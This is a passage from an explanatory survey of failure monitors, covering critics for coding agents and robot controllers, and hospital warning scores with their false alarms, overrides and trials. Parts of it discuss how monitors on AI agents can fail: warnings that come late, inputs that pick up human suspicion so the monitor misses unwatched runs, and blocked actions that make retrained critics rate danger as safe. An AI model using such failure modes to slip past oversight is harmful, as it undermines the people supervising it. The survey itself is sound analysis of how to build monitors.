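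Shen and colleagues also looked for a point of no return, after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. With 24 continuations, this requires all 24 to fail. The point typically came six steps after the largest drop. Like a dead end learned from hospital records, it depends on who is choosing the actions, because a person or a stronger agent might still succeed from there.

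These results suggest why the early monitors were weak. In many of these runs, the odds had changed substantially within the first third, so there was something to detect. But the decisive step usually looked like ordinary reading, which made up 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps, so counting errors and repeated actions would not reveal it.

Expert judges also often failed to identify the step at which the agent's chances fell. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the value just before and after 95 of the marked steps. The value did not drop at 64 of them. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at five of ten marked steps. The labels that Pan and colleagues used came from a different procedure and agreed well with human labels, but that does not guarantee that they mark the step at which the chances fell.

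Replay takes far too much computation for a live alarm, since each curve needed 331 continuations on average. It is more useful for testing or training critics. It is limited as a standard, though, because about a quarter of the runs could not be reproduced exactly and the 47 failures come from only 21 tasks, all of which the agent sometimes solved. In simulations, the method found the exact decisive step just 28% of the time, because several small drops can be hard to tell apart.

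### Robot warnings before the point of no return

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used the same approach with a simulated robot in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*. They ran the robot controller OpenVLA 500 times on ten household tasks, such as putting a book in a rack. A run failed if the robot had not finished after 520 steps, so every failure was a timeout, not an accident. They trained a simple predictor on the controller's internal activations, averaged over the last 40 steps. To find the point of no return, they restored saved simulator states and let the robot try again four times from each.

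Before that point, the predictor separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. The next table shows how the alarm performed on runs outside the predictor's training data. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the point of no return, measured only for failures flagged in time.

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Failures flagged in time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
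| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

These lead times are long, but the predictor may again have learned to identify the task rather than a failing run. The robot's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two coffee pots on a stove to 80% for the book. Based on the ten success rates, a predictor based only on which task the robot was doing would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 runs, almost the same as 0.71. The two figures cover different samples, so this doesn't prove that the predictor ignored the robot's behaviour, but showing that it used the behaviour would require a comparison within each task.

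The point of no return is also approximate. With four attempts per state, one success is consistent with a true success rate of about 5% to 70%. Attempts that start late can fail just because time runs out, so Rogers and colleagues excluded points of no return after step 420 when they calculated the AUROC.

Sudden jumps in the predicted risk were poor early warnings because, in 83% of cases, they came after the robot's estimated chance of success had fallen to 10% or less. The gradual rise in predicted risk before the jumps was more informative.

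### Does the value fall when the error happens?

Many robot critics estimate from video how far a task has progressed. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these estimates fall when an error begins. The benchmark covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, and people marked when each error began. For each run with a single error, the test finds the largest drop in the critic's value estimate and measures the time between the start of that drop and the start of the error, as a share of the run's length.

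Critics that had seen no example of the task misjudged when the error began by 25% to 48% of the run on average. If errors were equally likely to begin at any moment, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of 25%, and guessing at random would give 33%. The best of these critics, Flora, did about as well as guessing the midpoint would under that assumption. Critics that had seen one demonstration were off by 26% to 34%.

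A critic can do badly on this test and still judge finished runs well. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, gave successful runs a higher final value than failed ones in 90% of comparisons, and its values followed the order of events in successful runs almost perfectly. Yet the timing of its largest drop in value was off by an average of 30% of the run. As with the web-search agents, the final estimate was much more accurate than the timing of any warning.

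A drop in value is an unreliable early warning because values also fall during normal work. In one run, the value from a critic called RoboFAC dropped near the start of the error, but it had dropped further earlier in the run, when nothing was wrong. Values can also rise too soon. Several critics raised their values while a robot was trying to correct an error, and often did not lower them when the attempt failed. The best critic showed the expected rises and falls in only 39% of the test cases. An alarm that switches off when the value recovers could therefore stop before the error is corrected.

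### Checking an action before the robot carries it out

Camera images may look normal until the robot has made its mistake. *ReAP* tries to warn one move earlier by also examining the movement the robot is about to make. One network condenses the current images into a short list of numbers and uses the list to score the risk. A second network predicts how that list will change if the robot makes the proposed movement, and the first network scores the predicted list in the same way. An alarm sounds if either score is too high.

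The networks learn only from whether each run succeeded. The target risk is always 0 in successful runs, and in failed runs it rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The second network's prediction horizon is only one control step for OpenVLA and ten for the other robot controllers, so warning long before a failure depends on recognising signs of it within those few steps.

Replacing the proposed movement with one from another run of the same task lowered balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and the share of successful runs without an alarm) from 0.76 to 0.67. This is evidence that the network uses the movement and doesn't just recognise the task.

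Across four simulated settings, balanced accuracy averaged 0.80, and the first alarm came 41% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. Both figures are necessary because an alarm that sounded at the start of every run would be as early as possible but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. One older method was close to this extreme, with alarms 16% of the way through and a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

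The closest competitor, SAFE, monitors the controller's internal activations and uses conformal prediction on successful runs to set its alarm threshold. With OpenVLA, one version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.77 for *ReAP*, and raised the alarm 64% of the way through a run on average, compared with 33% for *ReAP*. With another controller, $\pi_0$, the two were almost equal in both accuracy and timing. The advantage of predicting the next state therefore depends on the robot's controller.

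On real robots, *ReAP* had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. Predicting the effect of each movement added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the controller took to choose the movement. But in simulation, balanced accuracy fell to 0.68 on tasks the monitor had not trained on, even after the researchers reset its thresholds for those tasks. The alarm times are also given as fractions of the whole run, so they don't show how many alarms came while the robot could still have completed its task.

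## How do hospital warning scores trade missed cases against false alarms?

Most monitors for robots and language-model agents are still research prototypes, but hospitals have used warning scores for more than two decades. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) estimates that these scores are used hundreds of millions of times a year. Records of their use show how often they miss patients who deteriorate, how often they raise false alarms, and how easily a test can overstate or understate their performance.

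### From points on a chart to machine learning

A warning score turns a patient's latest measurements into one number, and staff get an alert when it reaches a threshold. Nurses can add up the simplest scores by hand. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) assigns up to 3 points to each of five measurements, with more points for values further from normal. Under the rules listed in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* (Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues, 2021), a heart rate of 105 adds 1 point, 22 breaths a minute adds 2, and a systolic blood pressure of 95 adds 1. If the patient is alert and has a normal temperature, the total is 4, a common threshold for high risk. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is similar but also includes oxygen levels. Newer scores use machine learning to combine dozens of measurements, laboratory results and trends.

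Like a failure critic, a warning score estimates the risk of a defined bad outcome, usually death or transfer to intensive care. But most scores are trained directly on records of whether that outcome followed within a fixed window, often 24 hours. With a 24-hour window, a patient who dies after 25 hours counts as a case without the outcome. A score also predicts outcomes under usual care, whereas the values Fatemi and colleagues used to look for dead ends assume the best possible care.

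### Seven false alerts in eight

Epic Systems sells the software that many US hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. An external validation tests a model on patients outside the data used to build it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these, according to NHLBI, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

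| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, 843 had an alert, so the sensitivity is 33%. Of the 35,903 without sepsis, 29,775 had no alert, so the specificity is 83% and the false-alarm rate is 17%. Sepsis occurred in 843 of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%, so about seven in eight alerts were false. Doctors could also infer little from the absence of an alert, because sepsis occurred in 5.4% of hospitalisations without one, compared with 6.6% of all hospitalisations.

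### The same alarm when harm is rare

As in the corridor example, an alarm's PPV falls as harm gets rarer. If the prevalence $p$ is the share of cases that end badly, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + \text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-p)}$$

Suppose an alarm has the same sensitivity and specificity as the Epic model, but only 0.1% of cases end badly. Of 100,000 cases, 100 end badly and the alarm catches 33 of them. It also sounds in about 17,000 of the 99,900 harmless cases. The PPV is about 0.2%, so a person would have to check roughly 500 alarms to find one case that ends badly.

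Better sensitivity would barely help, because even an alarm that caught all 100 bad cases would have a PPV of only 0.6%. At a sensitivity of 33%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 17% to 0.24% to bring the PPV back to 12%. A monitor for rare accidents therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, and measuring a rate that low takes thousands of harmless runs.

### What counts as sepsis

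Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan study found 0.63. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a study author, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

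A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Sepsis may be harder to recognise in patients who are already very sick.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had done so. The threshold at each health system was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

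| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At Michigan it caught 60% of cases, compared with 33% for the old version at the same false-alarm rate in the 2021 study. PPV rose only from 12% to 13% because a smaller share of patients in the new data had sepsis. This comparison is rough because the two studies define sepsis differently. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but not the best PPV, again because a smaller share of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds show that even a locally trained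 score needs a locally chosen threshold.

The 60% sensitivity leaves out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, sensitivity falls to between 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

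Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in the Boston area without showing the scores to clinicians. Across three standard definitions of sepsis, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 and the PPV from 6% to 11%. The definition with the highest AUROC had a PPV of only 7% because it also had the fewest cases.

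Part of the high AUROC came from easy comparisons, because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Monitors for coding agents have a similar problem, since much of their accuracy comes from telling hard tasks from easy ones.

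### Counting patients or counting alarms

The figures above mostly count each patient once, however often the score crossed the threshold, but staff have to deal with every alarm. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new Epic model by patient and by prediction on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. Counted by patient, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they checked at every hour of each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

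Counting by patient hides false alarms in two ways. For patients who developed sepsis, the method included only the last eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that an early false alarm often muted a later correct one. They used Epic's general version, and a locally trained one would probably do better. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual scores over the next four hours, but the PPV was only 2% to 4%.

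How often staff recalculate a score also affects the number of false alarms. Gadhoumi and colleagues applied MEWS to 3,410 intensive care patients to predict emergencies such as cardiac arrest. When they recalculated the score with every new measurement, it gave 0.19 false alarms per patient per hour. Calculating it every two hours from the worst recent readings cut this to 0.08, while sensitivity stayed at about 80%. In a unit with 20 patients, false alarms would fall from almost four an hour to fewer than two.

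### A stronger score

eCARTv5 is among the best-tested scores for general deterioration. It feeds 97 variables into gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, developed it on 901,491 admissions and tested it on 1,769,461 past admissions to 21 other hospitals. The AUROC for death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS. It was 0.828 in a further 205,946 admissions for which the software calculated scores in real time.

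| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5, 93 or more | 51.8% | 9.0% | 16 hours |
| NEWS, 5 or more | 49.7% | 5.4% | 17 hours |
| MEWS, 3 or more | 38.9% | 5.7% | 13 hours |
| eCARTv5, 97 or more | 38.6% | 14.2% | 5 hours |
| NEWS, 7 or more | 28.0% | 9.9% | 3 hours |
| MEWS, 4 or more | 22.6% | 10.4% | 2 hours |

At the lower thresholds, eCARTv5 gave about ten false alarms for every true one, while NEWS gave more than 17 at a similar sensitivity. Raising eCARTv5's threshold from 93 to 97 reduced its false alarms to six for every true one, but also lowered its sensitivity by 13 percentage points and shortened the median warning by 11 hours. eCARTv5 scores are also not probabilities of deterioration, since only 9% of scores of 93 or more were followed by deterioration within 24 hours.

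The lead times include alarms that count as false in the PPVs. At the lower threshold, a quarter of eCARTv5's lead times were 68 hours or longer, but an alarm counts as true in the PPV only if the patient deteriorates within 24 hours.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, with thresholds matched as closely as possible to those of NEWS. These are the per-stay results for three of the scores at the lower threshold.

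| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alarm | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 20% | 84% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 32% | 84% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 33% | 82% |

eCARTv5 would have set off alarms for 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS while missing only 66 more deteriorations. Epic's index, a proprietary AI model, did worse than a score that a nurse can work out on paper. The AUROCs are higher than in the study by Churpek and colleagues partly because Edelson and colleagues picked one random moment from each stay instead of using every measurement.

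Both papers have authors affiliated with AgileMD, the company that obtained US regulatory clearance for eCART, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be valuable. Two earlier studies from other universities appeared to favour Epic's index over NEWS. One of them counted calls to a hospital's emergency response team as deterioration. Edelson and colleagues point out that this could have helped Epic's index if staff saw its score before deciding to call.

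A model from a hospital in Wigan, England, shows how much the choice of threshold can affect a comparison. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) report a PPV of 60% for the model's red alerts, compared with 16% for NEWS2, the current version of NEWS, at its emergency threshold of 7. But red alerts require a risk score of 80, a level the team chose to make the PPV as high as possible. At a risk score of 20, the model performed about as well as NEWS2 at 7. The model plausibly has an advantage because it uses trends over the previous 12 hours, while NEWS2 can keep triggering alerts for a patient whose breathing is always fast but who isn't getting worse.

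Much of the older evidence is weaker than these large studies. Gerry and colleagues reviewed 95 papers on warning scores and rated every one at high risk of bias. Only 15% of the validation studies checked calibration.

### Alarms that repeat what doctors already know

A score can look accurate because it picks up signs that doctors are already worried. The first Epic model, for example, used antibiotic orders as an input. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues that tested this model using only scores from before treatment began. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

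The new version does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they used scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that AUROC did not fall for scores before antibiotics or blood cultures under the definition used in training, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores before the first lactate order. The new version therefore seems to add some information beyond what doctors already suspect, though how much depends on which order counts as the first sign of suspicion.

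The labels can still be wrong after late scores are removed. The main definition in both studies counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as healthy, so a correct alarm for that patient counts as false. An alarm can also count as correct only because it prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that define the outcome. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Transfer to intensive care, the more common of the two outcomes that eCARTv5 predicts, is also a clinician's decision.

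Missing tests cause a related problem. In the data used in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023), 51% of emergency patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A model can learn from this that an untested patient is probably safe. One published model even filled in missing results with −9,999. If a doctor overlooks sepsis and orders no test, such a model may report a low risk, which reassures the doctor and delays the test further. Prasad and colleagues call this an awareness deadlock.

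One model uses only age, sex and measurements that nearly every patient has on arrival. Its AUROC was 0.74–0.79 at four hospitals. Adding a question about major illnesses and three yes-or-no questions for staff raised the range to 0.78–0.83. These models may rank patients less well than one that uses test results, but they can give a warning before anyone has ordered a test.

A monitor on an AI agent could have the same flaw if its inputs include signs of human suspicion, such as a supervisor opening the agent's log or running extra checks. Supervisors do this when they are worried, so these signs would precede many recorded incidents and make the monitor look accurate, but it would fail in runs that nobody was watching. A developer can test for this by using only scores from before the first human reaction. Limiting the inputs to the agent's own actions removes these signs, but the training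 labels may still cover only the harms that somebody noticed.

### Outcomes that treatment removes

A correct alarm can look false in the records if treatment prevents the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to an alarm with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds steady, the record shows a high predicted risk with no bad outcome.

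Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. An alarm sounds for 60 of them and for 90 others. In one hospital, nobody acts on the alarm. In another, staff treat everyone it flags and save half of the 60. In a third, staff wrongly think the alarm means treatment is hopeless and withhold it, so 30 of the 90 others, who would have recovered, also deteriorate.

| | Nobody acts | Treatment saves 30 | Withheld care harms 30 |
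|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Flagged and recovered | 90 | 120 | 60 |
| Deteriorated without an alarm | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 69% |
| Measured PPV | 40% | 20% | 60% |

All three hospitals use the same alarm, but it appears least accurate where it saved lives and most accurate where it led to harm. In simulations with a published hospital model, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) found that the measured AUROC dropped substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's true accuracy had not changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can keep its good AUROC while its use harms patients, and that a lower AUROC after deployment is sometimes a good sign.

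A lower AUROC can also mean that the model really has become worse. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) notes that patients, treatments and measurement methods change over time, so a score needs regular updates. Hospital records alone may not show which explanation is right. A silent test like the one by Dutta and colleagues keeps the alarm from influencing treatment, but Wong and colleagues could not run one because their hospitals already relied on the alerts.

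If a shield on an AI agent blocks every action it flags, none of those actions causes harm, so every correct block looks like a false alarm in the logs. A developer who retrained the critic on these logs without marking which actions were blocked could train it to rate the flagged situations as safe.

A developer can check a block by replaying the run with the shield off in a sandboxed copy of the system, much as Shen and colleagues replayed failed coding runs. This works best when the harm would occur inside the copied system, as with a deleted file. A sandbox can't show how a real customer would have reacted to an email that the shield blocked.

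## What do clinicians do with alarms, and do patients benefit?

A warning score helps a patient only if someone notices the alarm, believes it and does something useful that they would not have done otherwise. Clinicians often dismiss, or override, alarms. Some overrides are good decisions and others are dangerous, but the usual statistics don't distinguish between them.

### Two reasons for an override

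Sometimes the clinician has information that the score doesn't include, for example that a patient's heart is racing because they have just climbed the stairs. In other cases, the clinician has stopped reading alarms because most are false, a problem researchers call alert fatigue.

Suppose an alarm sounds for 100 patients, 12 of whom are deteriorating, which is about the share of correct alerts from the first Epic sepsis model. A well-informed doctor overrides 80 of the 88 false alarms and one true one, and so misses one deteriorating patient. A tired doctor overrides 81 alarms without reading them, and so misses about ten deteriorating patients on average. Both doctors have an override rate of 81%.

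Most data on overrides come from medication alerts, which appear while a doctor is ordering a drug and check the order against rules about doses, allergies and drug interactions. Unlike deterioration scores, these alerts don't predict how the patient will do. They are easier to study because the final order shows whether the doctor changed anything, whereas a doctor who looks at a deterioration score and decides to wait may leave no record of that decision.

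### Medication alerts

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) examined 102,887 medication alerts shown over 18 months in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul (*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*). Doctors overrode 63.8% of them. The software showed each alert as a line of text in the order form, so it did not interrupt the doctor's work.

Residents (doctors in specialist training) overrode 64% of their alerts and faculty members 56%, and the gap remained after adjustment for the type of patient, alert and drug. This suggests that overrides did not mostly reflect expertise, since senior doctors would then have overridden more often. Residents also received more alerts, about 260 each compared with 17 per faculty member. That pattern fits alert fatigue, although Yoo and colleagues did not measure fatigue directly. Doctors still paid some attention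 to the alerts, because they overrode allergy alerts less often (52%) than dose alerts (65%), and alerts for the sickest patients less often (57%) than those for the least sick (69%).

Someone has to review overrides one by one to find out whether they are justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of medication alerts, in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In most of the studies that judged the overrides, pharmacists or doctors compared the stated reasons with guidelines and patients' charts. Reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but 0% to 95% of drug interaction overrides. The wide range for drug interactions probably reflects different standards among reviewers as well as different behaviour by doctors.

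The override rate can mislead because it doesn't separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. In one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 82% of allergy alerts and 68% of interaction alerts. But 96.5% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 62% of the interaction overrides. That is about 29 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 allergy alerts and 259 per 1,000 interaction alerts.

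The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The software may lack information about that earlier tolerance. A promise to monitor protects the patient only if the monitoring happens.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates. Even in this group, 68% of the overrides were appropriate. Many of the inappropriate ones exposed patients to serious risks, such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. In a review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that looked at harm from drugs linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

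### A sepsis alert that annoyed its users

There is less evidence on why doctors ignore sepsis alerts. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a March 2022 survey of trainees at a hospital in Pennsylvania. The hospital's software showed a pop-up whenever a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria for sepsis. Of the 80 respondents who knew of the alert, 50 (62.5%) complained of fatigue from excessive alerts. Only 92 of the 673 trainees replied, and annoyed trainees may have been more likely to reply.

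The trainees' answers include both reasons for overriding an alert. Of the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, 75% said the alert flagged patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% said it flagged patients they were already treating. Alarms for patients already being treated are correct and would raise the alert's PPV, but doctors learn nothing new from them.

Doctors also could not record in the pop-up that treatment was under way, although they could record that they suspected a cause other than infection, that the patient had just had surgery, or that they planned comfort care. Nearly half of those who knew the alert did not know how to suppress it. A third also heard about it again from nurses. Of the 67 critics surveyed about a plan to switch the alert off temporarily, 59 agreed with it.

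### A score built from nurses' concerns

The CONCERN Early Warning System uses machine learning to detect signs of nurses' worry in patient records and predict deterioration within the next 24 hours. Nurses may notice that a patient looks paler or recovers more slowly after being turned in bed, well before any measurement crosses a threshold. When they are worried, they check the patient more often and write more comments than hospital rules require.

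*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which sets out the idea behind the CONCERN score, notes that colleagues rarely look at such comments. In a paper chart, a nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have no equivalent. CONCERN therefore shares one person's worry with the whole team. It relies on signs of human suspicion by design, because the doctor may not know what the nurse has seen. That reliance would be a flaw in a score meant to find what nobody has noticed, and CONCERN can't help if no nurse has noticed anything.

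*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) tested the system in 74 units of four US hospitals, 37 of which were randomly assigned to see its score. In those units, a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name showed the patient's risk and was updated hourly. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers could click on the icon for an explanation. It did not interrupt their work, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to deterioration.

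| | Score shown | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | About 9% shorter |

The 2024 preprint reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its averages and its adjusted ratio of 0.914 both imply about 9%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly.

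Rossetti and colleagues interpret the extra transfers as patients being rescued earlier. That is plausible, since a warning can save a life only if someone acts on it, and moving a patient to intensive care is one way to act. But some of the transfers may have been unnecessary, and each one used a scarce bed.

NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% with usual care, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. These raw rates probably overstate the score's benefit, because 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the units that used the score. Applying the adjusted reduction of 35.6% to the usual-care rate gives about one death prevented per 300 patients, which would still be a large benefit from displaying a coloured icon.

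Two features of the analysis could exaggerate the benefit. First, it counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event, so it left out deaths that followed an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The adjusted results imply about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected, so this rule could explain the whole drop in deaths only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died. Second, the trial excluded patients who received an order not to resuscitate before any bad event. If a red icon prompted staff to discuss such orders sooner, some patients who later died would have been excluded from the CONCERN group but not from the comparison group. This effect is harder to estimate.

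### Why a prompt response is weaker evidence

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) puts a sepsis alert in the patient's record and asks a clinician to confirm it. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied five hospitals where TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert had flagged before antibiotics began. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026).

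Nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Suppose the alert has no effect. On well-staffed wards, 10% of 500 flagged patients die, and staff confirm 80% of the alerts promptly. On short-staffed wards, 20% of another 500 die, and staff confirm 40% promptly. Overall, 13.3% of the patients with a prompt confirmation die, compared with 17.5% of the others, a difference of 4.2 points caused by staffing alone.

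Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but they couldn't adjust for factors missing from the data. The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias for these reasons. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result concerns the benefit of responding quickly, not of installing TREWS. The CONCERN trial randomly assigned which units saw a score, which tends to balance differences in staffing and illness.

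### Other trials

Few studies measure whether patients benefit from alarms. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of emergency sepsis alerts, and only three of them looked at care or patient outcomes after hospitals began using an alert.

Randomised trials have not shown clearly whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. By June 2024, there had been seven trials, with 3,409 sepsis patients in total. Their combined odds ratio for death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18), which is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or some harm. In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics, patients received them about five minutes sooner on average with alerts, a difference that could be due to chance.

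Taj and colleagues found nine studies, up to May 2026, of AI tools that gave advice to clinicians during adult medical care. The review doesn't include CONCERN. One of the nine tested a chatbot as a diagnostic aid, and another tested AI that reads heart tracings in primary care. Besides TREWS, these are the ones that tested a warning in hospital:

| Warning | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration score that remote nurses review (19 US hospitals) | Hospitals not yet using it | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days |
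| COMPOSER, a sepsis alert for nurses (US) | Period before the alert | 17% lower death rate in hospital |
| Sepsis flag plus a message to a pharmacist (US) | Randomised patients | 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the next 28, compared with 22.5 |
| Sepsis alert on a shared screen (Thailand) | Randomised shifts, with an older alert | 68% had antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% |
| Warning of high risk of death from a heart tracing (Taiwan) | Randomised patients | 3.6% died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% |
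| Warning of a weak heart from a heart tracing (Taiwan) | Randomised patients | More diagnoses, but no difference in deaths within 30 days |

The alerts usually changed what clinicians did, but the evidence that they saved lives is much weaker. Of the four studies with fewer deaths, three, including TREWS, were not randomised. The fourth, the first Taiwanese trial, was randomised, and the benefit was mainly among patients whose tracing showed a high risk. One would expect this pattern from a warning that works, since only high-risk patients should need a different response, though Taj and colleagues treat it as a reason for caution.

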